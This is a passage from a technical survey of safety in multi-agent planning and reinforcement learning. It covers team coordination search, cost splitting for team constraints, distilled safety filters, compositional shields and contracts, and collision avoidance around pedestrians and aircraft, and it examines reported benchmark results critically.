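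Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose between a and b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 currently chooses a 90% of the time, agent 1 earns the team an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 by choosing a and −8.4 by choosing b. Agent 1 therefore settles on a, agent 2 follows, and the team never earns the 6.

Their algorithm makes two changes. Early in the search, it gives extra weight to high rewards by maximising

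$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right]$$

instead of the average reward. With λ = 1, option a scores 1.9 and option b scores 3.7, so both agents move to b. The algorithm then lowers λ to zero, so the final policy is for ordinary expected reward. It also moves each policy only part of the way towards the best response, so the agents keep visiting situations that a sudden change would have made impossible. Each agent has a fixed number of memory states, and its policy says which action to take and which memory state to move to after each observation. One round of improvement then takes time that is polynomial in the size of the model and the memory.

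The table compares total rewards on four standard problems. In Dec-Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger and have to coordinate which door they open. In the other problems, robots collect cans, push boxes that may take two robots to move, or visit sites on Mars. For their own method, Sinha and colleagues report the best result from five starting points.

| Problem | Steps | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA* | Best response with two memory states |
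|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
| Recycling robots | 2,000 | Not reported | 6,154.94 | 6,154.56 |
| Box pushing | 50 | 1,134.70 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 252.63 |

Best response scored 30% below the best result in the long version of Dec-Tiger, but only 11% below it with four memory states. It scored 1.4% below the best result in box pushing, nearly matched it in recycling, and had the highest score in Mars rovers. In the 100-step version of box pushing, the full method scored 2,352, while every version that lacked one or both changes to the search scored less than 800.

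The largest problems were not the hardest. In Mars rovers, agents that reacted only to their latest observation did about as well as agents with more memory, but in Dec-Tiger such agents lost points overall. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the field needs benchmarks that require more memory, not just ones with more states. All four problems are also small by practical standards, with at most a few hundred states. None of the three methods enforces a safety limit in these tests, so a designer who needs one must add it to the objective or check the finished plan.

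Jordan and Kamgarpour show that agents can sometimes learn without a central planner or any messages. In their setting, each agent's state and observations depend only on its own actions and chance, and the agents affect one another only through their rewards. Old observations must lose their relevance, so that each agent can act on only a few recent ones. The agents then approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that no agent can improve by changing its own, and the work doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents. The result doesn't cover the two rovers, because they look at the same rocks. An equilibrium is also not necessarily safe or even good, as the example of the team stuck on a reward of 2 shows.

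### Adding a limit on the whole team's risk

Kalagarla and colleagues limit a team's constraint violations with an adjustable penalty, much as CC-POMCP does for a single agent. They solve the team problem once for each penalty value, and the final policy is a random mixture of all the resulting plans.

When a team uses a mixture of plans, its members must all pick the same one. Suppose the rovers mix two safe plans, one in which rover 1 takes A and rover 2 takes B, and one in which they swap. If each rover tosses its own coin, they end up in the same tunnel half the time. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore give all agents the same seed for their random number generators, so that they pick the same plan without exchanging messages.

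One test of the method used two agents in a grid of narrow lanes, some of them one-way. Agent 2 had to visit two places in an order that only it knew, and the agents had to stay in their lanes and avoid each other. Each could see where the other was. The team had to meet all these requirements with a probability of at least 70%, and it achieved 72%. In the four single-agent tests, the method met the target once and missed it three times by one to four percentage points.

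The theory allows such shortfalls, since it guarantees only that the probability won't fall too far below the target. Part of the permitted shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. For the team test's 50 rounds, that part alone is more than 30 percentage points, so the measured 72% is much more informative than the guarantee.

### Training with full information and acting on local observations

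For larger teams, researchers usually replace explicit planning with reinforcement learning, most commonly through *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training in a simulator, a neural network called a critic receives the whole state and estimates how good each agent's choices were. These estimates help train the agents' policies, which receive only what each agent will observe in use. After training, the designer discards the critic, and each agent runs its policy alone.

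If the limit applies to the whole team, the critic also has to identify which agents caused a violation. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) consider three robots pushing a package that must not touch an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, a robot that was moving the package towards the goal learns to stop pushing, and the team can get stuck. Their method calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the worst violation of the run and divides the penalty accordingly.

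Let Δc be the amount by which a violation has just exceeded the worst one so far. With N agents, agent i receives the cost

$$\tilde c_i = N\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j},$$

where z_i is the size of its influence. If the package goes 6 cm deeper into the obstacle and the three influences are 4, 1 and 1, the robots receive costs of 12, 3 and 3. The average is still 6, so splitting the cost doesn't change the team's total.

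The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the package reached the goal without touching an obstacle. MAPPO is a standard learning method for teams, and MAPPO-L is a version that gives every agent the same penalty for a violation.

| Obstacles | MAPPO, no limit | MAPPO-L | Split cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

Splitting the cost helped most with one obstacle. With three obstacles, the package avoided contact in only 17.4% of runs under the split-cost method, compared with 21.2% under MAPPO-L. In a traffic simulation, six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared central area. The split-cost method kept 71% of the traffic that MAPPO let through and reduced the time above the congestion limit to 0.3% of MAPPO's. MAPPO-L controlled congestion about as well but kept only 43% of the traffic.

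The method lowers the number of measured violations but does not guarantee that a trained team will respect the limit. It also measures how much an agent influenced a violation but not in which direction, so a robot that pulled the package away from the obstacle can receive as much of the cost as one that pushed it into the obstacle.

The same is true of the network defense system that *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) tests in a simulator. Five agents, each with its own partial view of the network, defend it for 500 steps. They may restore machines at most 50 times per run, and each restoration takes a machine offline for a while. They are also limited to 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack and 20 changes to firewall rules.

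Agents trained only to stop the attacker exceeded the restore budget in every run, averaging 311 to 430 restores. Silva added a penalty for using each budget and a rule that blocks actions once their budget is used up. In 600 test runs, this cut the average from 355 restores to 15.5, and only 0.3% of runs exceeded the budget. A more elaborate version, which also estimated tail risk and the attacker's behaviour, exceeded it in 13.8% of runs. An agent that never restored anything would also stay within this budget, so these figures don't show how well the agents defended the network.

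Silva presents the prices as a practical way to enforce budgets, not as a guarantee that the agents will stay within them. The blocking rule can't guarantee this either, because it takes effect only after a budget has run out. If five agents share a budget with one restore left and each performs a restore in the same step, they exceed the limit by four.

### Learned policies with a proven bound

Some designers use a central safety filter during training and teach the agents to act without it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses a control barrier function that corrects all agents' commands together. Such a filter needs every agent's state and proposed action, and the number of pairs of agents it must keep apart grows quadratically, from 3 for three agents to 190 for twenty.

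In one test, when the filter was simply removed after training, the agents collided in 98% of runs. The filter had corrected every bad command during training, so the agents had never experienced the consequences. They had also never seen what to do when a collision was close. Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The agents learn only from the corrected commands, not from the ones they proposed. A program also generates situations in which a collision is about to happen, runs the filter on each, and trains the agents to imitate the filter's commands.

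How closely the agents imitate the filter then limits how unsafe they can be. Let h be the safety margin for one pair of agents or one obstacle, and let ν be how much faster the agents reduce it than the barrier condition allows. For agents that set their velocity directly, with time steps of length Δt and a barrier condition of the form α times h, the margin satisfies

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu_t.$$

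The factor in front of h_t shrinks the effect of old errors, so they don't add up without limit. If a run starts with h at or above zero and ν never exceeds ν_max, then h never falls below −ν_max/α. For example, if α is 2 per second and the agents never exceed the allowed approach speed by more than 0.1 metres per second, they cross the margin by at most 5 cm. A 10 cm buffer then rules out a collision.

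In practice, ν is known only on average, so Gadipudi and colleagues also bound the probability of a collision, assuming that the invented situations cover those the agents will meet. In the same example, if the root-mean-square value of ν is 0.01 metres per second and the coverage is perfect, the probability of using up the buffer is at most 0.25% at any one step. Over 100 steps, which is five seconds in their simulations, this upper limit rises to 25%. For agents that control their acceleration, which is more realistic, errors from the time steps can use up most of the buffer, so the researchers relied on tests.

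With local sensing, the trained agents had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs, 600 of which involved only one agent. Each setting had 300 runs, so the true collision rate in any one setting could still be as high as 1%. In the hardest setting, with three agents and four obstacles, 93% to 95% of agents reached their goals. The researchers then tested policies trained with three agents in larger teams. With randomly placed starts and goals, teams of up to eight agents had no collisions, but 3.3% of runs with twenty agents had a collision. Each agent needed 0.6 milliseconds per decision, while the central filter needed 16.9 milliseconds with twenty agents.

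Gadipudi and colleagues also flew the policies on small drones, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact. A motion-capture system measured the drones' positions, and a computer on the ground worked out what each drone would have sensed, so the flights didn't test the policies with noisy readings from real onboard sensors.

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep a safety controller on every agent and let the agents learn only where to go next. Each controller uses a direct formula to remove the part of a command that would bring its agent too close to an obstacle or a neighbour. The controller never changes, so it also protects the agents during training. Guo and colleagues prove that the team stays safe in continuous time if all agents start safely and a few technical conditions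 hold.

In a task where agents had to spread out over several goals, 49% reached a goal safely when each headed straight for it with the safety controller on, and 87% did with learned intermediate goals. The share of agents that stayed safe throughout a run was 99.8% in that task and between 98.6% and 99.9% across all six tasks. At 98.6%, a team of three could have an unsafe agent in up to 4.3% of runs.

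The remaining violations are consistent with the proof, because the simulations don't meet its conditions. They run in discrete time steps, and each controller considers only a limited number of nearby agents and obstacles. The agents also can't see everything around them, so they can't keep their distance from neighbours they haven't detected.

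## Turning a joint safety rule into rules each agent can follow alone

Agents that may not detect one another need rules that are safe in combination, whatever each agent sees. A designer can compute such rules in advance as shields. The main difficulty arises even with only two agents and nothing hidden.

### Two agents and one unsafe combination

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, and the team gets the highest reward from (1,0). For the two rovers, 1 could mean entering a narrow tunnel and 0 could mean waiting outside.

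The simplest local rule lets an agent take only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does. Neither agent can then choose 1, because the other might choose 1 too. Both agents always play 0, and the team never earns the reward for (1,0). If agent 2 promises to play 0, agent 1 can safely choose either action, so the team can play (1,0).

The promise rules out (0,1), which is also safe. No pair of local rules can allow all three safe joint actions, because if each agent is allowed to play 1, both can do so in the same step. In a table with agent 1's actions as rows and agent 2's as columns, the safe joint actions in this example form an L, but the joint actions allowed by local rules always form a rectangle. The designer therefore has to choose a rectangle that fits inside the L.

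Shields for teams differ in how much information they need while the system runs:

| Design | Information needed during a run |
|---|---|
| One central shield | Every agent's state and proposed action |
| One shield per region | The state and proposed action of every agent in the region or about to enter it |
| Local shields from a logic solver | Each agent's own observations |
| Promises in a fixed order | The few variables that each agent can see |
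| Contracts certified together | Enough for each agent to work out its own allowed actions |

### One shield for the whole team

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a central shield from a rough model of the surroundings and a safety rule, such as "the agents never collide". A program combines the model and the rule into a game that the team plays as a single player against the surroundings. In each round, the surroundings determine what the agents observe, and the team responds with a joint action. The program then finds the winning region, which is the set of game states from which the team can obey the rule forever.

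During a run, the shield corrects any joint action that could take the team out of the winning region, changing as few agents' choices as possible. Suppose a blue agent is in cell 3 of a corridor and an orange agent is in cell 4. If blue chooses to stay and orange chooses to move left, the shield makes orange stay too. Orange also receives a penalty, so it learns to avoid such moves.

The team never breaks the rule if the model covers everything that can happen. In the two-agent example, a central shield allows all three safe joint actions. But it needs every agent's position and intended action before anyone moves, which requires instant communication.

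In tests with two agents in four small mazes, agents with the shield never collided. The same learning method without a shield averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions in evaluation, and it earned less reward in three of the mazes. With a simpler learning method and no shield, some collisions remained even when the penalty for them was high, and in two mazes the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

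ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents in these mazes, because the work grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### One shield for each region

To handle larger teams, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into regions and compute a smaller shield for each. A shield covers the agents currently in its region. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

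In the corridor, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. If orange wants to move from cell 4 to cell 3 while blue stays in cell 3, the first shield blocks the move. Since orange may have to stay in cell 4, the second shield can't let a third agent in until orange has left.

This design has the same guarantee as a central shield, and it prevented every collision in the mazes. But in one maze, the average reward fell from 73.9 with a central shield to 38.0 with regional ones. Agents can lose time waiting to cross borders between regions. In two further tests with four agents, agents without shields collided 207 times in one test and 14,419 times in the other over 20,000 training episodes, while agents with shields had no collisions.

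Regional shields save computation only if few agents meet in the same region, because each shield must still check every combination of the agents it covers. Each shield also still requires observations of those agents and coordination with neighbouring shields.

### Splitting a central shield into local ones

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes the need for agents to communicate during a run. Its algorithm takes a finished central shield and builds a separate set of allowed actions for each agent in each situation. It starts with one safe joint action and tries to add more actions, one agent at a time, accepting a new action only if every combination it creates is safe.

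In the two-agent example, the algorithm might start with (0,0). Letting agent 1 play 1 adds only (1,0), which is safe, so the algorithm accepts it. Letting agent 2 play 1 would then add (0,1) and (1,1), so the algorithm rejects it. Agent 1 has the right of way, but agent 2 would have it if the algorithm had considered agent 2 first. The algorithm ignores rewards, so it may give the right of way to the wrong agent.

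Each agent must also track the shield's internal state without seeing what the others did, which can be impossible. For example, if water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether another agent has closed the valve. The algorithm therefore also rejects actions that would leave an agent unsure of the shield's next state.

In a grid where two agents had to avoid each other, the central shield allowed an average of 23.3 of the 25 possible joint actions, and the local shields together allowed 22.1. The local shields were stricter mainly when the agents were close together. Agents with local shields had no safety violations and earned about as much reward as agents with a central shield.

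In another test, agents had momentum but could see only their relative positions. From random starting positions, agents without a shield averaged 116 violations in 100 episodes. The local shields prevented all of them by working out the agents' relative speed from successive positions.

The method works only if all the agents see the same safety-relevant facts, such as the distance between them. They don't need to see everything, but the method fails if one agent sees an obstacle that another can't.

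### When the same observation calls for different actions

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends local shields to agents with different observations. A rectangle gives each agent a set of actions such that every combination is safe. For each state, a program lists the rectangles that can't be enlarged and must then choose one. After an observation, an agent may take only the actions that are in its set for every state that fits the observation.

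A poor choice of rectangles can leave an agent with no allowed action. To avoid this, the rectangles should make the agent with less information predictable. For example, suppose two agents must choose the same action in state X and opposite actions in state Y, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If agent 1 always plays 0, agent 2 must play 0 in X and 1 in Y, but it can't tell which state it is in. If agent 2 always plays 0 instead, agent 1 can play 0 in X and 1 in Y.

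With two possible rectangles in each of 100 states, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations to consider. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis therefore turn the choice into a logical formula for a SAT solver, with three conditions:

1. Each state has exactly one chosen rectangle.
2. If the chosen rectangle for a state excludes an action, the agent may not take that action after any observation it could receive in that state.
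3. Every observation leaves the agent at least one action.

If the solver finds a solution, the agents can never reach an unsafe state and always have an allowed action. They don't need to communicate or see the full state. But no algorithm can always decide whether a team has a safe set of local rules, so this one sometimes fails to find a shield that exists. This can happen when the agents need a longer memory than the designer gave them.

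In the hardest test, two agents had to move at every step but could see only neighbouring cells. Each had a flashlight that could reveal the other agent up to five cells away for one step and then had to recharge. Of the methods tested, only the one with the solver succeeded in making local shields. The table shows the average rewards, with violations per 100 episodes in brackets for agents without a shield.

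| Grid | Recharge time | Local shield, no memory | Local shield, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10 | 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10 | 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

With one step of memory, an agent could still use what it saw just before the light went out, so the shield could allow more actions. Tripakis and Amato (2024) explain in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* that when agents know almost nothing about each other's positions, they have to follow a protocol chosen in advance.

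On the larger grid, local shields with memory did better than the central shield, although the central shield had more information. The difference may be due to chance, since the central shield's results varied widely between runs. But an explanation that Melcer and colleagues suggest for another of their tests could plausibly apply here too. A central shield may block an action because of something the agent can't see, so the same action seems to the agent to work only some of the time, which makes learning harder.

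### Blind agents that follow a timetable

Yang and Yoshida show that memory can make a team safe even if its members observe nothing. In their "blind agents" example, two agents start from known cells on a small grid and have to reach their targets without ever being in the same cell at the same time. Their observations never change, so a shield that used only the current observation would have to allow the same actions at every step, and no such shield works in this grid. But the agents can count steps, so a shield with memory can allow different actions at different steps.

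The designer first writes a *shield process*, which is a short program that lists the safe states for each stage of a run. In this example, it lists three arrangements of the agents that must follow one another, the last of which has both agents at their targets. If the agents don't start from the expected cells, the process fails. Software then turns this program into local shields in three steps:

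1. It builds an automaton that keeps track of the current stage.
2. It builds a global shield, which combines the stage with the states the team could be in. For each agent, this shield gives a set of actions, chosen so that every combination leads to a safe state for the next stage.
3. It builds a local shield for each agent, which receives only that agent's observations. The local shield keeps track of every situation of the global shield that fits those observations, and allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them.

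The blind agents have only one possible situation at each stage, so each local shield amounts to a timetable of allowed actions. For instance, an agent might have to wait one step while the other clears the way. A model checker confirmed that the probability of a collision is zero whatever policies the agents follow, and that the shields always leave each agent at least one allowed action.

The timetable depends on a known start and on moves that work as expected. If a wheel might slip, the team could be in any of several arrangements after each step, and there might be no action that is safe in all of them.

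Yang and Yoshida also tested two general-purpose shields on random 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles, which left seven free cells. The agents chose at random among their allowed actions. An agent's view is the number of cells it can see in each direction.

| Agents | View | Shield | Collided | Reached targets | Ran out of safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 27.3% | – |
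| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | Cautious | 0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 3.1% | – |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Both shields prevented every collision, but the cautious one rarely let the agents reach their targets. Its actions must be safe in every state the team could be in, and often the only such action is to stay still. The permissive shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so the actions in a branch need to be safe only in the states that fit that combination.

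This advantage depends on how much the agents can see. An agent knows only its own observation, so several branches may still be possible, and it may take only actions that all of them allow. With no view, the branches often have no allowed action in common. The permissive shield then leaves no permitted action, which happened in 32.5% of runs with two agents. The collision rate of zero doesn't cover what would happen if the agents kept moving after that point, so they would need a fallback.

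In another test on 3 × 3 grids, agents that learned with the permissive shield reached their targets more often than agents that learned without one, and never collided. Agents that learned with the cautious shield did only slightly better than agents moving at random.

### Promises in a fixed order

Computing a central shield first, as Melcer and colleagues do, becomes too slow for large teams. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes each local shield separately and links the shields through guarantees about each agent's behaviour. Its main example is a line of cars in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. Each car knows its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them.

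Most of the cars can't guarantee on their own that they will never hit the car in front, because a car that is hit from behind comes to a standstill and can no longer control that distance. The designer therefore starts with the last car, which has nothing behind it. Its shield guarantees that it will never hit the car in front. The next car's shield can assume this and make the same guarantee to the car ahead of it, and so on up the line.

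Brorholt and colleagues prove that the whole team is safe if each shield relies only on promises made earlier in the order. This rules out circular reasoning. If the proof that car 2 is safe assumed that car 3 was safe, and the proof for car 3 assumed that car 2 was safe, both cars could be unsafe without contradicting either proof. In the two-agent example, agent 2 first promises to play 0, which it can do whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1's shield then relies on that promise.

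Each agent needs to see only some of the variables, and the agents never communicate. An agent's local shield treats a situation as safe only if it is safe for every possible value of the variables that the agent can't see.

Local shields take much less time to compute than a central one. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full distance of 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use a copy of it.

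The order can also simplify learning. Once no car has to account for being hit from behind, its driving depends only on the cars ahead. The cars can therefore learn one at a time, from front to back, each following cars that have already finished learning. In the ten-car test, where a lower score meant smaller gaps, this method scored 26,435, while cars choosing at random within their shields averaged 71,871. The best policy learned without shields scored 16,854, but only by driving close enough to risk a crash.

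A second test involved a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, none of which was allowed to overflow. Two of them supplied customers and were also not allowed to run empty. One of these two couldn't meet its customers' demand from its outside supplier alone, so its shield relied on a guarantee that the tanks upstream wouldn't run empty either. Computing the shields took less than a second. Agents that learned one at a time had a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a central learner with the same shields and 291 for the best agents without shields.

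The designer has to write the promises by hand, and the method doesn't work if two agents need to rely on each other.

### Contracts that depend on each other

Adalat and colleagues allow such mutual dependence. A *contract* contains one promise per agent, and the promises together must imply the team's safety rule. Each agent may assume that the others keep their promises. A program certifies the whole contract at once to avoid a circular argument.

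The program starts with every combination of a state and the progress of each promise. It removes any combination in which an agent has already broken its promise, or in which the agents have no rectangle of actions that keeps them within the remaining combinations. It repeats this until nothing more can be removed. The contract is valid if the starting combination remains.

This avoids the circular argument because the proof goes one time step at a time. All promises hold at the start, and if they hold at one step, every combination of allowed actions keeps them true at the next. Each agent relies only on assumptions about the future that the program has checked for all agents together. The team therefore obeys the safety rule in every run if the model is correct and each agent takes only its allowed actions.

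In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. Without promises from the holders, the runner has to stay out of the doorways, because either holder might step off its plate. The contract makes the holders stay on their plates until the goal is reached, so the runner can go through. In another test, an agent has a reserved route that must stay clear, but only its teammate can keep it clear, so an ordinary local shield for the first agent can't enforce the rule.

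A team may have several valid contracts. In the two-agent example, "agent 2 plays 0" and "agent 1 plays 0" are both safe, but only the first allows the best joint action. Adalat and colleagues let the team try each contract for a few episodes and then favour those with the highest recent rewards, while occasionally trying others. The team changes contracts only between episodes, so the guarantee covers each whole episode. Like the local shields of Melcer and colleagues, a contract allows only a rectangle of joint actions at any moment, but the team can choose the rectangle by its reward, and promises can cover many steps.

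If one of the valid contracts allows the best safe policy, the team can in principle earn as much as with a central shield. But the list may not include such a contract, and the agents may not learn the policy. The program can build promises only from facts the designer has defined, such as whether a holder has left its plate.

Ordinary local shields existed for only three of the six simulated tasks, and contracts improved on them in all three. Across the six tasks, the rewards with contracts approached those of a centrally controlled team. For a line of cars, the program checked 12,001 possible contracts and certified 22. For a task where agents had to gather food together, it certified 390 out of 4,097. In each task, at most two of the valid contracts were stricter than the safety rule itself, so the team had few extra promises to choose from.

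Adalat and colleagues' theory of optimal rewards assumes that the agents see the full state. When they see only part of it, the safety guarantee still applies if each agent can work out its allowed actions from the contract and its past observations. The blind agents could do this by counting steps. In the example with states X and Y, agent 2 could do so only if its allowed actions were the same in both states. The designer has to check this condition separately, because a valid contract doesn't ensure it.

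### If the model is wrong or an agent has no shield

Like single-agent shields, all these designs need a correct model. Melcer and colleagues report that several early versions of their models contained subtle but serious bugs. A local shield made from a faulty central shield will have the same faults.

If there is no model, a team can try to learn a shield instead. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) does this for cooperating agents that see the full state. Tripakis and Amato note that this kind of learning has to happen where a limited number of violations is tolerable. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) uses a shield that makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them. This makes the agents' policies safer on average but doesn't guarantee that any particular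 step is safe.

The guarantees also depend on which agents have shields. In the line of cars, the first car can drive unpredictably within the limits of the model, because the shield of the car behind it already allows for that. But if a human drives a car in the middle of the line, no shield prevents it from hitting the car in front, whose safety guarantee depends on not being hit from behind.

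## Planning around pedestrians, aircraft and others outside one's control

The designer can't equip the human driver in a line of shielded cars with a rule, nor can the designer do this for pedestrians, cyclists or other companies' robots. These agents follow their own goals, and a planner usually has no access to their plans. It can plan for their worst-case behavior, predict their motion, or model how they make decisions.

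### What each approach costs and how it fails

Planning for the worst case requires knowing only the other agent's maximum speed. The planner avoids every place the agent could reach in time, so the plan is safe whatever the agent intends, as long as the agent doesn't exceed that speed. But those places soon fill the available space. A pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds, so one person in the middle of a nine-metre-wide hall can block it. A robot that rejects every path that might be blocked will therefore stop, even though people routinely cross such halls. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

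Worst-case planning would be just as impractical for aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that eastbound aircraft fly at odd thousands of feet and westbound ones at even thousands, so they can pass with only 1,000 feet between them. An aircraft that suddenly descended at 2,500 feet per minute would cover 1,667 feet in 40 seconds, so a worst-case system would raise an alarm about ordinary passing traffic.

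Predicting how others will move leaves the robot more room. A simple predictor assumes that people keep walking at their current velocity, and a more advanced one learns from recorded tracks. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that many learned predictors don't indicate how wrong they might be. If the planner adds its own error margins, these grow with every step it looks ahead, and the robot may freeze again. A predictor that ignores the robot's influence on people also won't predict that they will step aside for it.

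A planner can model other agents' reasoning by treating their goals and beliefs as part of the hidden state. It can then predict, for example, that a pedestrian will probably let it pass. But if the pedestrian is also predicting what the robot will do, each prediction depends on the other in an endless chain. A team can end this chain by fixing everyone's rules in advance, but the planner can't set the pedestrian's rules. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, decided against such models for aircraft because solving them is intractable in general. The model may also be wrong. If it predicts that 99% of drivers yield at a junction when only 90% do, the planner underestimates the risk of pulling out by a factor of ten.

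A wrong model can be worse than none. Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated an encounter involving TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, which assumes that other aircraft will keep their current velocity. TCAS first told the pilots to climb. It then predicted too little separation and told them to descend, just before the other aircraft reduced its vertical speed. The two aircraft passed with only 59 feet of vertical separation, although they would not have come dangerously close without TCAS.

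When both aircraft had TCAS, 70% of the near-collisions that still occurred would not have happened without it, though wrong predictions may not have caused all of them. Overall, TCAS reduced near-collisions by 99%, so a flawed model can cause harm in some encounters and still be far better than no model.

### A shield that adapts to prediction errors

The shields that Sheng, Parker and Feng added to tree search in 2023 work only for stationary obstacles. The 2024 method extends them to moving people. The robot's exact position is uncertain because its sensors cannot distinguish the four cells in each two-by-two block. The distance it will move is also uncertain, since each move takes it two cells 90% of the time and one cell otherwise. The robot can detect people's current positions, but their future movements are unknown.

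A neural network trained on recorded tracks predicts everyone's position one, two and three steps ahead. The method then surrounds each prediction with a circle that should contain the true position 95% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction could set the radius from past errors if those errors always came from the same distribution, but people's behaviour changes as a crowd thickens or thins. The method therefore uses only the last 30 errors, and in the usual rank formula it replaces the fixed accepted risk with a value λ that it adjusts after each step:

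$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(\delta - \text{miss}).$$

Here δ is the accepted failure rate of 5%, α sets the speed of adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers λ 19 times as much as a correct bound raises it, and a lower λ leads to a wider circle. In the tests α was only 0.0008, so this adjustment had little effect. With λ near 0.05, the radius is the largest of the last 30 errors, and would switch to the second largest only after more than 350 correct bounds in a row. Most of the adaptation came from old errors dropping out of the window.

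The shield treats every cell inside a circle, or within half a cell of one, as unsafe. It computes a winning region for the next three steps, and the tree search discards any simulated action that leaves that region. Beyond three steps, the search runs without a shield, so the robot may enter a gap in the crowd that closes later.

Sheng and colleagues tested the method in simulation with pedestrian tracks from three public datasets, using separate tracks for training and testing. The table shows the share of time that the robot kept its distance and its average travel time, over 100 runs with the largest crowd in each dataset.

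| Dataset | People | No shield | Shield without error bounds | Shield with adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2%, 21.2 s | 94.3%, 21.9 s | 96.7%, 22.6 s |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1%, 20.2 s | 95.7%, 20.3 s | 98.2%, 20.3 s |
| GC | 200 | 89.5%, 39.6 s | 93.1%, 65.7 s | 95.1%, 74.3 s |

The adaptive shield met the 95% target in all nine settings, which covered three crowd sizes in each of three datasets. The shield that treated the predictions as exact met it in four. The adaptive shield added almost no travel time in the two smaller crowds but nearly doubled it in the largest. Most of that delay came from the shield itself rather than the error bounds. The shield added only 0.07 seconds of computing per step.

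A target of staying safe 95% of the time still allows frequent violations. In the GC test with 200 people, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.25. If that figure is in cells, like the required distance of 0.5, a typical run broke the rule at least once. The guarantee also applies only to a long-run average. After T updates, that average can fall short of 95% by up to (λ₀ + α)/(αT), where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. If λ₀ is 0.05, the guaranteed share is 31.5% after 100 updates and 88.7% after 1,000. The proof also assumes that the robot always has a safe action, but a dense crowd can leave it with none.

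The simulated pedestrians replayed recorded tracks, so they did not react to the robot. Real people might make the robot's task easier by stepping aside, or harder by stepping the same way as the robot. If their reactions made them less predictable, the error bounds would widen only after some predictions had failed.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

Aircraft collision avoidance is a practical example of designing for others' reactions. TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, are the last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control. They act mostly in the final minute before a possible collision, instructing pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

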